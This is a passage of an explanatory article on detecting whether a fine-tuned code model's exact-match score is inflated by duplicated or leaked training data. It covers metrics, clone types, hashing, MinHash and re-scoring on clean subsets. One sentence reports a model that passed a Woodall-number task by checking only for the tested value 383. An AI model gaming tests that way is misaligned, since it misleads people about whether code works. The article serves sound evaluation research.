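# How to tell whether a fine-tuned code model's high exact-match score comes from duplicated or leaked data

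## What an exact-match score shows and how seen data can raise it

A code model is a neural network that writes or edits program text, for example by completing a half-written function, repairing a bug, translating Java into C#, or turning an English description into code. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first pretrain a base model, which learns general patterns of code and natural language from a very large corpus, much of it from public repositories. They then fine-tune the base model on a smaller set of examples of one task, each pairing an input with the desired answer, to produce the fine-tuned model. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CodeBERT, which was pretrained on about 6.4 million code snippets and which researchers can fine-tune for code search on about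 92,000.

To evaluate a fine-tuned model, researchers divide a dataset of the task into a training split, which they use for fine-tuning, and a test split, which they hold back for scoring. (A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule and, usually, a fixed split.) This method assumes that every example is drawn independently from the kind of code the tool will be used on, as Allamanis (2018) explains in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*. A test example that also appears in the training data breaks that assumption, so the model's score on it is no longer evidence of how the model performs on new code.

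Exact match is the simplest way to score the test split. The scorer applies whatever normalisation the benchmark prescribes, such as collapsing extra white space, then compares the model's output with the reference answer token for token. Each item gets 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they are not, and the exact-match score is the average over all test items. Some papers call it accuracy or the perfect prediction rate. *CODE-DITING* (2025), which proposes a newer metric, still describes exact match as widely used in code synthesis. A score of 70% means that the model's output matched the reference answer for seven items in ten, but it doesn't show how the model produced those matches.

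### One function under three metrics

HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, includes a function that adds one to every element of a list. Here it is on one line, followed by two outputs that a model might give:

```python
def incr_list(l): return [i + 1 for i in l]   # reference answer
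def incr_list(l): return [x + 1 for x in l]   # output A: i renamed to x
def incr_list(l): return [i - 1 for i in l]   # output B: wrong sign
```

Output A is correct, and output B is wrong on every non-empty list of numbers. Exact match gives both of them 0.

BLEU, a metric that code researchers borrowed from machine translation, gives partial credit for overlap. In the definition that *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) sets out, one counts what share of the output's single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference, takes a weighted geometric mean of the four shares, and multiplies by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference:

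$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\right)$$

If each name, number and symbol counts as a token, output A has shares of 14/16, 11/15, 8/14 and 5/13, which give a BLEU of about 0.61. Output B, the wrong program, scores higher, with shares of 15/16, 13/15, 11/14 and 9/13 and a BLEU of about 0.82. Chen and colleagues found that failing programs often have higher BLEU than working ones. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) likewise saw little correlation between BLEU and passing tests, and they point to renamed identifiers as one reason.

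The third metric, pass@k, ignores the text and runs the program. A problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts passes all its tests. To estimate this without too much noise, Chen and colleagues draw n attempts per problem (they used 200), count the c that pass, and compute the chance that a random k of the n would include a passing one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

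If three of ten attempts pass, that gives 30% at k = 1 and about 92% at k = 5. Output A passes and output B fails, as they should.

Tests can be too lenient, though. Austin and colleagues describe a model that was asked to write a function recognising Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on). Its function checked whether the input was 383, the only Woodall number in the tests. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. Exact match is too strict. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) notes that it cannot account for the many programs equivalent to the reference.

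### Why memory moves exact match so much

That strictness makes a high exact-match score suspicious in some settings. A model that has learned the task can write many correct programs, but only one of them matches the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer leaves some choices open, such as what to call the counter or whether to return early, and a skilled model makes the same choice as the reference's author 90% of the time. If the choices are independent, the model matches the whole string 59% of the time with five choices and 12% of the time with twenty. Real choices are not independent, and fine-tuning teaches a model the habits of a dataset, so the match rate falls more slowly than this as choices are added. If a model reproduces a stored answer, its match rate hardly falls at all. A high score on long outputs therefore requires either that the input nearly determines the answer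 or that the model has seen the answer before.

Measured scores fall as code gets longer. In *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on twelve datasets. On Bugs2Fix, where the model must repair a Java method, CodeT5+ reached 18.44% on methods of up to 50 tokens and 7.84% on those of 51 to 100. Longer methods may well contain harder bugs too, so length may not explain the whole drop. The same model reached 70.6% when translating C# into Java. The two languages are closely related, and the input already supplies the names and most of the order, so it nearly determines the answer. But some test inputs in that dataset also appear verbatim in the training split, and one cannot tell from the 70.6% alone how much the duplication and the similarity between the languages each contributed.

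Short, formulaic outputs are the innocent exception. Anybody who writes a Java getter will write much the same line, and a match with the training data is then no evidence of copying. Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota (2022), in *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions by Cloning*, give an idea of where this stops. They took a T5 model pretrained on about 2 million Java methods, fine-tuned it on several hundred thousand more, and had it fill in missing blocks in about 16,000 test cases. Around 10% of its predictions were exact copies of training code, apart from layout and comments. Among predictions of four lines or more there were practically none. (This was the small version of T5, so the cut-off may not carry over to larger models.)

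Correct predictions in that experiment were also more likely to contain cloned code. Ciniselli and colleagues rightly take this as a reason to clean datasets more carefully. But the correlation would appear even if the model never copied anything, because common code is both easier to predict and more likely to be in the training set.

### How seen data reaches the score

Train–test duplication, where a test item or something very close to it also appears in the fine-tuning data, is the most direct way seen data can raise the score. It can happen without carelessness, because a random split can put copies of the same file on both sides. Allamanis calculates that if a file has v copies and each goes into the training split with probability k, the probability of this is 1 − k^v − (1 − k)^v. With a 60–40 split, that is 48% for two copies and 91% for five. In Concode, a benchmark of Java methods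 with English descriptions, he counted 68.7% of the methods as duplicates, and he calculates that a random 60–40 split would leave 77.8% of the test items with a counterpart in training. Across ten datasets, he found some metrics inflated by up to 100%.

A test input that also appears in the training data may not raise the score, because its answer there may be different. Liu and colleagues compared test inputs with training inputs and found that accuracy generally rose with similarity but dropped when the inputs were identical. This is probably because dataset makers had removed examples whose input and answer both matched, but had kept those with the same input and a different answer. On Android_S, a code-review dataset, the similarity between the test answer and the training answer rose to about 0.6 as the inputs grew more alike, then fell to 0.4 for identical inputs. A check that compares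 only inputs would count these items as leaked, even though the training data often paired the input with a different answer.

Test items can also leak at an earlier stage, through the pretraining corpus. Hernández López and colleagues note that benchmarks and pretraining corpora both draw heavily on GitHub, so overlap is to be expected even when each dataset is clean on its own. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub. More than ten public repositories there held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site that supplies part of the APPS benchmark. Writing problems by hand reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out. Austin and colleagues had crowd workers write their benchmark from scratch, but they point out that a task like reversing a string will surely be in the training data in some form, and that the workers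 may have consulted web pages that were also in the training data.

Repeated items within the test set distort the score even if the model never saw them in training. Allamanis shows that if a share d of the test set consists of surplus copies, the reported score is a weighted average, equal to (1 − d) times the score on distinct items plus d times the score on the surplus copies. For example, if 20 of 100 items are surplus, a model that scores 30% on the distinct items and 80% on the surplus copies scores 40% overall. Repeated inputs can also lower the score when their reference answers differ, because a model that gives one output per input cannot match them all. Liu and colleagues found repeated inputs within the test sets of ten of their twelve datasets, typically with different reference answers.

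Training data can also contain paraphrased or translated copies, which give the same problem in other words or the same solution in another programming language. A model can learn the method of solution from these copies, but not the exact string. They will probably raise pass@k more readily than exact match, except where the task itself is translation and the input supplies the names needed for an exact match.

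### Kinds of copy, and how common they are

Research on code clones has standard terms for how similar two snippets are. The definitions below follow Hernández López and colleagues, and the examples are all clones of `return [i + 1 for i in l]`.

| Clone type | What may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | white space, layout, comments | `return [i+1 for i in l]  # add one` |
| Type 2 | also names, literals and types | `return [x + 2 for x in nums]` |
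| Type 3 | also added, changed or removed statements | `print(l); return [x + 1 for x in l]` |
| Type 4 | different syntax, same function | `return list(map(lambda v: v + 1, l))` |

Only a Type-1 clone in the training data contains the exact answer. A Type-2 clone contains its structure, which is enough if the model can take the right names from its input. In the experiment by Ciniselli and colleagues, about 10% of predictions were clones of training code when only Type-1 clones counted and about 80% when Type-2 clones counted too, so a figure for "cloned code" means little unless the reader knows which type it covers.

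*DéjàVu*, a 2017 study by Lopes and colleagues that Máj (2023) reprints in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, is the best-known count of duplicate files across GitHub. Lopes and colleagues collected 4.5 million projects in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, leaving out forks (GitHub's one-click copies of a project), and found 85 million distinct files among 428 million. They summarise this as 70% of the code being clones of previously created files, but the raw counts give about 80%. The 70% is close to the unweighted average of the four languages. Exact copies made up 40% of the Java files, 71% of the Python, 73% of the C++ and 94% of the JavaScript, where many projects include whole folders of downloaded libraries. Leaving out files of fewer than 50 tokens hardly changed these shares, so empty and trivial files don't explain the duplication.

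These are counts of whole files, while a benchmark item is usually a single function. Duplication is probably higher among functions, at least in Java. Hernández López and colleagues cite a study of 23,000 projects in which duplication was more common among methods than among files. Curated datasets contain fewer duplicates than raw GitHub because their makers filter them. In the ten that Allamanis examined, the share of duplicates ranged from 4.7% to 68.7%, with Concode the highest.

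### The rival explanations

A fine-tuned model's high exact-match score can have four sources, and more than one may contribute on the same test set.

A model with a high exact-match score may have learned the task. Fine-tuning can teach a model a lot from few examples. Austin and colleagues fine-tuned models on 374 examples and tested them on 500 separate problems, and the share of problems solved rose by about 10 percentage points across most model sizes. A training set that small is unlikely to have contained many of the test answers. However, they scored solutions by running tests. Under exact match, a model can also raise its score by learning the naming and layout conventions of one dataset, which is real learning but may be of little use on other code.

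A high score can also come from an easy or repetitive task, where the input determines the answer or a few stock answers cover many items. The original T5, which Liu and colleagues include as a model pretrained only on natural language, scored 62.4% on C#-to-Java translation after fine-tuning, so it cannot have reached that score mainly by recalling Java from pretraining. The remaining explanations are learned skill, an easy task, and duplicates in the fine-tuning data.

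If the model is copying from its fine-tuning data, its exact matches should be concentrated on test items that have a close match in the training split. Recall from pretraining need not follow that pattern, because the recalled items may have no counterpart in the fine-tuning data and the base model may already be able to produce them. For a one-line getter, all four explanations can hold at once, and probably no check will separate them. It is easier to distinguish them on long answers that could be written in many different ways.

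## Finding test items that also occur in the fine-tuning data

Checking whether a model's exact matches cluster on test items with a close match in its fine-tuning data requires a list of those items. Whoever fine-tuned the model has the fine-tuning data, and often anyone can download it. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) call comparing test items with this data straightforward relative to searching the pretraining corpus. The comparison is still easy to get wrong, mostly because people compare the wrong parts of the examples or trust a similarity threshold chosen for other data.

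The steps, ordered from fastest and most certain to slowest and least certain, are normalising the text, looking up exact copies of inputs, outputs and input-output pairs, searching for near-duplicates, and reading a sample of the results by hand.

### Normalising and hashing

Copies of a function often differ in line breaks or comments, so the first step is to remove these differences. Hernández López and colleagues split each snippet into tokens and dropped the comments, using Python's own tokeniser for Python and a parsing library for Java. For ordinary-language text, Chesnokov and Mingazov converted variant forms of the same character to one form, lowercased everything and collapsed white space (*Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise*, 2026). Lowercasing code is risky because `Item` and `item` can be different things, and Python code has to keep its indentation, which carries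 meaning. The matching should also ignore any difference that the scorer ignores. If the scorer ignores white space, a training answer that differs from the reference only in white space would earn full marks, so the check has to count it as a match.

Exact copies are then easy to find. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and with a function such as SHA-256, different texts practically never do. One stores the codes of all training examples in a table and looks up the code of each test item. *Granite Code Models* (2024), which describes a family of open code models, cleaned its training data by first using SHA-256 to find exact copies and then running a slower search for near-duplicates.

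How much the first step catches depends on what the dataset's makers have already removed. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, examined SecretBench, a benchmark for finding passwords and keys in source code. Of its 97,479 code contexts, 69.3% were exact copies of another context and a further 8.7% were near-duplicates. The makers of the ten datasets that Allamanis examined had already taken steps to remove exact copies of files, and the duplicates that remained were largely near-duplicates. Finding no exact copies is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

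When searching for near-copies after exact copies, it is safer to keep one representative of each group of exact copies. Soltaniani and Ghafari describe computing similarities only among the contexts that had no exact copy, so a near-copy of an exactly duplicated context could pass as unique.

### Inputs, outputs and pairs

Each example needs three hashes, one for the input, one for the output and one for the pair. Many dataset makers compute only the third. Suppose a code-review dataset contains method A four times, and the developers changed it to B twice, to C once and to D once. Removing identical pairs leaves A→B, A→C and A→D. A random split can put A→B and A→C in the training split and A→D in the test split. No pair occurs in both splits, but the input A does, and the model has been fine-tuned on two other outputs for it.

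This probably happened in the six code-review datasets of Tufano and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues studied. In each dataset, more than 20% of the test inputs were identical to a training input.

Only a pair match means that the fine-tuning data contains the test input with its correct output. An input-only match tends to make a model that copies give the wrong answer. An output-only match means that the answer string appears in the training data with a different input, which is common for short answers and usually harmless. A count of pair matches should require the input and output to match the same training example. Otherwise, an input found in one example and an output found in another will look like a leaked pair.

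The inputs need their own search because near-duplicate problems can have different solutions. *ReMaRL* (2026) screened a set of training problems against HumanEval and found one that was almost the same as HumanEval's problem 117. Both ask for a function `select_words(s, n)` that picks words by their number of consonants, and both use "Mary had a little lamb" as an example. Their solutions differ, so comparing solutions alone could easily have missed the match. *ReMaRL* removed the problem and set aside 156 candidate training rows as a precaution.

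### Fingerprints of names and literals

For near-duplicates one needs a measure of similarity, and the usual one is Jaccard similarity, the number of elements that two sets share divided by the number of distinct elements in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The tool that Allamanis released applies it to identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) and literals (numbers and strings), and ignores keywords, operators and punctuation. It takes two fingerprints of each file. The first is a set, which records which identifiers and literals occur. The second is a multiset, which also records how often. Two files count as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.8 on the sets and above 0.7 on the multisets. Here are two small functions to try it on:

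```python
def total_price(items, tax):            # first function
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price * item.count
    return total * (1 + tax)

def total_price(items, tax):            # second function
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        if item.count > 0:
            total += item.price * item.count
    return round(total * (1 + tax), 2)
```

The first function has nine distinct identifiers and literals: `total_price`, `items`, `tax`, `total`, `0`, `item`, `price`, `count` and `1`. The second has the same nine plus `round` and `2`, so the set similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. The multiset intersection takes the smaller of each token's two counts, and the union takes the larger. The first function has 15 token occurrences and the second has those 15 and five more, so the multiset similarity is 15/20, or 0.75. The pair passes both thresholds.

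If we copy the first function and only rename `item` to `x`, the sets share eight of ten elements (0.80) and the multisets share 12 of 18 (0.67). The pair therefore fails the duplicate test, even though any reader would recognise the copy. Changing `*` to `+` leaves both fingerprints unchanged, which matters for program repair, where the buggy and corrected methods may differ only in an operator.

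In practice the tool would skip all these comparisons, because it leaves out files with fewer than 20 identifiers. This cut-off makes sense for whole files, but it can exclude much of a benchmark made up of short functions. Anyone who reports "no duplicates found" should therefore also report how many test items the tool never compared.

### The most similar training input by BLEU

Liu and colleagues used BLEU-4, the n-gram overlap score from the previous section, as a measure of similarity between examples. They compared each test input t with every training input and kept the highest score:

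$$S(t) = \max_{i}\ \text{BLEU-4}(t, t_i)$$

They also recorded which training example produced the maximum. This is worth doing with any measure, because one can then compare that example's output with the reference answer and see whether copying it would have helped.

BLEU counts every token and is sensitive to order, so its scores can differ from the fingerprint scores. The version of `incr_list` with the wrong sign lost points on BLEU but had a perfect fingerprint score of 1.0.

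The share of test inputs with a maximum similarity above 0.6 varied widely across the twelve datasets. It was 0.05% for CodeReview, 25% for Concode, 61% for C#-to-Java translation and 86% for Ovirt_M, which contains methods of 50 to 100 tokens from one project's code reviews. The Ovirt_M figure probably overstates how many test inputs are copies. Methods from one project share names, idioms and Java punctuation, and the maximum reflects only the closest of thousands of training inputs. For Ovirt_M, a cut-off of 0.6 mostly separates typical code from unusual code. However, more than 60% of its test inputs were still above 0.8, and these are worth examining more closely.

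### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

Comparing every pair of documents becomes slow as the dataset grows. A million documents form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and Leskovec (2024), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, estimates that comparing them all takes about five days at a million comparisons a second. MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons.

The method first represents each text as the set of its shingles, or k-grams, which are all its runs of k consecutive tokens. Suppose we put all possible shingles in a random order and note which of each text's shingles comes first. Of all the shingles in either text, each is equally likely to come first, and the two texts agree exactly when that shingle belongs to both. The probability that they agree therefore equals their Jaccard similarity, which is the share of all their distinct shingles that occur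 in both texts. Repeating this with, say, 100 random orders (in practice, 100 hash functions) gives each text a signature of 100 numbers. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the similarity of the texts.

The second part saves the time. One cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and hashes every band. Two texts become a candidate pair if they agree completely on at least one band. For texts of similarity s, the probability of agreeing on one band is s^r, so the probability of failing on all b bands is (1 − s^r)^b. The probability of becoming a candidate is therefore:

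$$P = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

Take 20 bands of 5 and a pair with similarity 0.8. The chance of agreeing on one given band is 0.8⁵, or 0.328. The chance of failing on all twenty is 0.672²⁰, or about 0.00035, so the search misses roughly one such pair in 3,000. More numbers per band make the curve steeper. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) used 450 bands of 20, and the formula gives these chances for the two settings:

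| Similarity of the pair | 20 bands of 5 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 99.5% |

Computing the true similarity of each candidate pair, as *Granite Code Models* did, takes extra time but filters out dissimilar pairs. It can't recover similar pairs that never became candidates. Anyone who uses the second setting and lowers the threshold to 0.7 will therefore miss, without noticing, most of the pairs whose similarity is near 0.7.

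A fine-tuning set is often small enough that one can skip this method and compare every test item with every training example. With 2,000 test items and 100,000 training examples, there are 200 million pairs, which take a little over three minutes to compare at Leskovec's rate. Comparing every pair also avoids the method's misses. The method becomes necessary with millions of fine-tuning examples, or for searching a pretraining corpus.

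### Shingle length, threshold and unit

A similarity threshold means little without the shingle length. For example, the `incr_list` function has 16 tokens. Renaming its loop variable produces a version whose Jaccard similarity to the original is 11/19 (0.58) with two-token shingles and 4/20 (0.20) with five-token shingles. With thirteen-token shingles the similarity is 0, because every run of thirteen tokens contains the variable. So Zhou and colleagues, who used pairs of tokens and a threshold of 0.7, ran a far looser search than *INFUSER* (2026), which used runs of 13 words and a threshold of 0.8. *INFUSER* found no matches between its own data and about 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples. This rules out near-verbatim copies but not paraphrases, as the paper notes.

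Published similarity thresholds go as high as 0.95, in *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025). The right threshold also depends on snippet length. In *Multi-threshold token-based code clone detection*, Golubev, Poletansky and colleagues (2020) measured similarity as the number of shared tokens divided by the length of the longer snippet. They labelled pairs of Java snippets by hand to see how low the threshold could go before more than 10% of the newly found pairs were false. With SourcererCC, a widely used clone detector, it could go down to 75% for snippets of 19 tokens, 60% for 65 tokens and 50% for 215 tokens. Short snippets can pass a low threshold just because they contain the same keywords and names in a different order. Using several thresholds at once found 41% to 57% more clones than the best single threshold.

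Golubev and colleagues, however, were looking for reused code. For an exact-match score, the question is whether the training data contain the answer, and a long method that is half the same as the reference will seldom supply it. It seems sensible to use a strict threshold on the outputs and a looser one on the inputs, and to run the comparison at two or three thresholds to see whether the conclusion changes. Plotting the similarities also helps, because if few pairs lie near the threshold, moving it slightly will make little difference. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* made this check for its own threshold.

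The unit of comparison should be the benchmark item. If a test function with 50 distinct shingles appears word for word in a training file with 1,000, their Jaccard similarity is only 50/1,000, or 0.05, and no threshold in use would flag the match. Splitting the training files into functions first solves this problem, as does measuring containment, the share of the smaller text's shingles that also occur in the larger. *INFUSER* calculates the number of shared shingles from an estimated similarity J as J(|A| + |B|)/(1 + J), where |A| and |B| are the two texts' shingle counts. This gives 50 here, so the containment is 50/50, or 1.

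### Splitting by project or by date

Anyone who can fine-tune the model again can also split the data by project to reduce duplication between training and test files. For Java-Large, a dataset of Java files, Allamanis calculates that a random split by file leaves 24.1% of the test files with a duplicate in training, on average. The dataset's own split, which keeps each project's files together, leaves 8.9%. These remaining duplicates presumably come from projects that copied from each other. But splitting by project also changes what the test measures. If developers will use the tool inside projects it was trained on, a random split is closer to real use, and it is better to remove the duplicates from that split instead.

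Splitting by date, with older code for training and newer code for testing, does not reliably keep duplicates out of the test set. Many of the near-duplicates that Allamanis found in a JavaScript dataset were different versions of the same file, and a date split puts the old version in the training data and the new one in the test set. Old code copied into a new project may also get a new date. A more direct remedy, whatever the split, is to group near-duplicates first and then put each whole group on one side.

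### False alarms in a 2026 audit

Chesnokov and Mingazov's audit of data for 1C:Enterprise, a business-software platform whose programming language uses Russian words, shows how much the number of overlapping items found depends on what one matches. Their benchmark has 3,413 question-code pairs, and the model must find the right code for each question. This tests retrieval rather than generation, but the matching works the same way. Some pairs come from forum discussions and the rest, called "fastcode", from a catalogue of snippets. They compared both parts with 784,057 synthetic training examples, first by exact match and then by flagging any item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data.

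| Share of test items that matched | Forum (2,883) | Fastcode (530) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: question | 0.03% | 8.68% |
| Exact: code | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Exact: question and code as a pair | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 13-word run: question only | 0.03% | 6.60% |
| 13-word run: code only | 6.24% | 14.15% |
| 13-word run: both | 0.00% | 2.08% |
| 13-word run: any | 6.28% | 22.83% |

The share of fastcode that overlaps with the training data can be 22.83% or 0%, depending on how overlap is measured. The exact question matches were 46 titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array", which two people could easily write independently. For texts shorter than 13 words, the test compared the whole text, so it flagged the same 46 titles again. Much of the code overlap was boilerplate that recurs throughout the language. Removing every flagged item hardly changed the model's score, which is consistent with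 most of these matches being harmless.

A single shared run of 13 words is also a crude test for long snippets, because a longer snippet is more likely to contain a run of boilerplate. For code, it is better to record how much of the snippet matched.

### Rewritten copies, and reading a sample by hand

The opposite error is to miss copies that somebody has rewritten. *SourcererCC* (2015), which introduced the clone detector that Allamanis adapted, tested it on a benchmark of Java clones that people had validated. The detector found all the pairs that differed only in layout and comments, and nearly all of those that also differed in names. It found 93% of the pairs that were 90% to 100% similar and 61% of those that were 70% to 90% similar. That last figure fell to 48% for pairs from different projects, probably because different projects use different names and the detector compares names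 exactly as written. Of all the pairs in the benchmark, 98% were less than 50% similar, which suggests that a lot of code does the same job without looking alike.

For exact match, the missed duplicates that matter most are copies with a few renamed variables, in tasks where the input supplies the names. Replacing every name with a placeholder and running the search again can find them, but it will also produce many more false alarms.

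Every automatic search misses some duplicates and flags some pairs that aren't duplicates, so somebody has to read a sample of the flagged pairs. Allamanis read 200, half from a Java dataset and half from a JavaScript one, and all were true duplicates. Zhou and colleagues had eight people with programming experience label every pair that their search had flagged between software-engineering benchmarks and a pretraining corpus. Only 1,950 of 6,691 pairs, or 29%, were real duplicates. The difference is less surprising given that Allamanis compared whole files with at least 20 identifiers, whereas Zhou and colleagues used a loose measure to compare items of all kinds, including bug reports.

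The share of flagged pairs that were real duplicates also varied widely between benchmarks. In QuixBugs, a set of small buggy programs, all 84 flagged pairs were real. The counts were 193 of 240 for APPS, 221 of 2,175 for SWE-Bench, and 7 of 198 for Refactory, another repair benchmark. A precision figure from another dataset therefore can't replace reading one's own matches.

The labelling scheme of Zhou and colleagues is easy to reuse and has four classes: unrelated, related but for different purposes, equivalent in meaning, and exact copies apart from formatting or comments. Two people labelled each pair, and a third settled disagreements. For an exact-match score, one would want to split the third class by whether the training example contains the reference answer token for token. The sample should also include some pairs from just below the threshold, because reading only flagged pairs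 can't reveal what the search missed. With 100 pairs, the estimated share of real duplicates has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, which is small enough to tell 29% from 100%.

### Repeated items inside the test set

The same search can find repeats within the test set. Each test item is compared with all the others but not with itself, since that comparison would always score 1. Liu and colleagues did this using maximum BLEU-4. They found that 11% of the test inputs in Android_S and more than 10% in Ovirt_M were identical to another input in the same test set. The two Bugs2Fix test sets had no identical inputs.

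Here too, one should compare inputs and outputs separately. If both are the same, the item counts twice, and one can keep a single copy or, as Allamanis suggests, give each of c copies a weight of 1/c. If the inputs are the same but the reference answers differ, the repeats limit the highest possible score. For example, if the repeated inputs in Android_S all came in pairs with different answers, the highest possible exact-match score would be 94.5%. The best model in that study reached 15.2%, so this limit had little effect on it, but it could matter for a model near the top of an easier benchmark.

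Grouping near-duplicates needs more care than grouping exact copies. Allamanis's tool treats A and C as near-duplicates if A resembles B and B resembles C. He found that this did no harm for whole files. Among short functions, however, a chain of small differences can join snippets that have little in common, so it makes sense to read the largest groups first.

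## Scoring the model again without the duplicated items

The test items that match something in the fine-tuning data form the duplicated subset, and the rest form the clean subset. The next step is to score the model on the clean subset alone. This takes only a record of which items the model got right, so the model doesn't have to be retrained or run again.

Let p be the share of test items in the duplicated subset, and let E_dup and E_clean be the exact-match scores on the two subsets. The score on the whole test set, E, is their weighted average:

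$$E = p\,E_{\text{dup}} + (1-p)\,E_{\text{clean}}$$

Subtracting E_clean from both sides gives the inflation, which is the number of points by which the whole-test score exceeds the clean score:

$$E - E_{\text{clean}} = p\,(E_{\text{dup}} - E_{\text{clean}})$$

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, use the same quantity for overlap with pretraining data and call it the estimated performance gain.

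A large overlap doesn't always inflate the score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 52% of Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, overlapped with the training data of Meta's Llama 3 models, with virtually no effect on their scores. In that case p was large, but the gap between the subsets was close to zero. The inflation also can't exceed p(1 − E_clean), because E_dup can't exceed 100%, so duplicates can add little to the score of a model that already does well on clean items.

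### Twelve datasets scored twice

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on each dataset's training split and took one output per test item. For two of the strongest models, CodeReviewer and CodeT5+, they then removed the test items whose input had a BLEU-4 similarity above 0.6 to at least one training input, and recalculated the score without retraining the models.

On C#-to-Java translation, 61.2% of the test items were above that threshold. CodeT5+ scored 70.6% on all items and 53.09% on the rest, so the inflation was 17.5 points. Rearranging the first formula gives its score on the similar items:

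$$E_{\text{dup}} = \frac{0.706 - 0.388 \times 0.5309}{0.612} \approx 0.817$$

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,000 methods, with 500 correct out of 612 similar items and 206 correct out of 388 clean ones. The table shows the same calculation for CodeT5+ on some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Similar items | Score on all | Score on clean | Inflation (points) | Implied score on similar |
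|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 59.8% | 63.9% | 42.0% | 21.9 | 78.6% |
| C# to Java | 61.2% | 70.6% | 53.1% | 17.5 | 81.7% |
| Ovirt_M (code review) | 85.7% | 20.0% | 14.2% | 5.8 | 21.0% |
| Bugs2Fix, up to 50 tokens | 62.8% | 18.4% | 14.8% | 3.7 | 20.6% |
| Concode | 25.3% | 21.9% | 18.4% | 3.5 | 32.1% |
| Google_S (code review) | 60.9% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 1.0 | 14.9% |
| Bugs2Fix, 51 to 100 tokens | 21.8% | 7.8% | 7.1% | 0.7 | 10.5% |
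| CodeReview | 0.05% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 0.0 | too few items |

CodeReview's score has little inflation, as the formula implies, because its test set contains almost no similar items. The score for Java-to-C# translation falls by about a third when the similar items are removed.

On Google_S, CodeReviewer's score rose from 11.81% to 12.61% when Liu and colleagues removed the similar items. These scores are consistent with 78 correct out of 691 similar items (11.3%) and 56 out of 444 clean ones (12.6%). The 1.3-point difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about four points, so it may be due to chance.

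Removing identical inputs may also have raised the score on Google_S, where they make up at least a third of the similar items. Accuracy generally rose with similarity. For CodeT5+ on the shorter Bugs2Fix methods, it went from around 10% on items with a similarity below 0.2 to nearly 25% on those above 0.8. But it dipped for identical inputs, probably because of the conflicting answers described earlier. It is therefore better to score three groups separately: items whose input and answer both match one training example, items whose input appears in training with a different answer, and items that are only similar to a training example.

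BLEU barely changes when duplicated items are removed. When Liu and colleagues removed the similar C#-to-Java items, CodeT5+'s average BLEU fell from 0.93 to 0.91, while its exact-match score fell by a quarter.

### Where the method comes from

Allamanis brought this comparison to code models after noticing that researchers had not examined how duplicated code affected their results. He split each dataset at random, with 50% for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing, and usually trained the model with the duplicates left in. He scored it on the test set twice, once with the files that had a near-duplicate in training and once without them. Only the test set changes between the two scores, so the difference can't come from a change in training.

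| Task | Model | Measure | With duplicates | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | small neural language model | accuracy | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| The same, names only | small neural language model | accuracy | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Naming a method from its body | code2vec | F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| Naming variables | JsNice | accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Completing text strings | PHOG | accuracy | 43.9% | 25.6% |
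| Writing documentation | sequence-to-sequence model | BLEU | 13.9 | 12.3 |

His often-quoted figure of up to 100% inflation comes from the second row, where 17.7% is about twice 8.6%. The same result can be described as a 51% fall or as 9.1 percentage points, so it helps to check which of these a paper reports as inflation. Scores fell most for names and text strings, probably because they are rare and hard to predict unless the model has seen the file. Exact match on generated code requires every name to be right, so it is probably sensitive to duplication too.

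None of these models were pretrained and then fine-tuned, as today's fine-tuned models are. Allamanis also found that the gap widened as his language model's capacity increased, and concluded that duplication affects larger models more. That seems right for different sizes of one architecture, but newer results show that it doesn't hold between different kinds of model.

### Newer results for fine-tuned models

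The largest recent drop in exact match is in program repair. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) examined VulRepair, a version of CodeT5 fine-tuned to repair security vulnerabilities, whose makers reported an exact-match score of 44%. Yadav and Wilson became suspicious when systems trained on the same dataset made repairs that required information found only in the corrected code.

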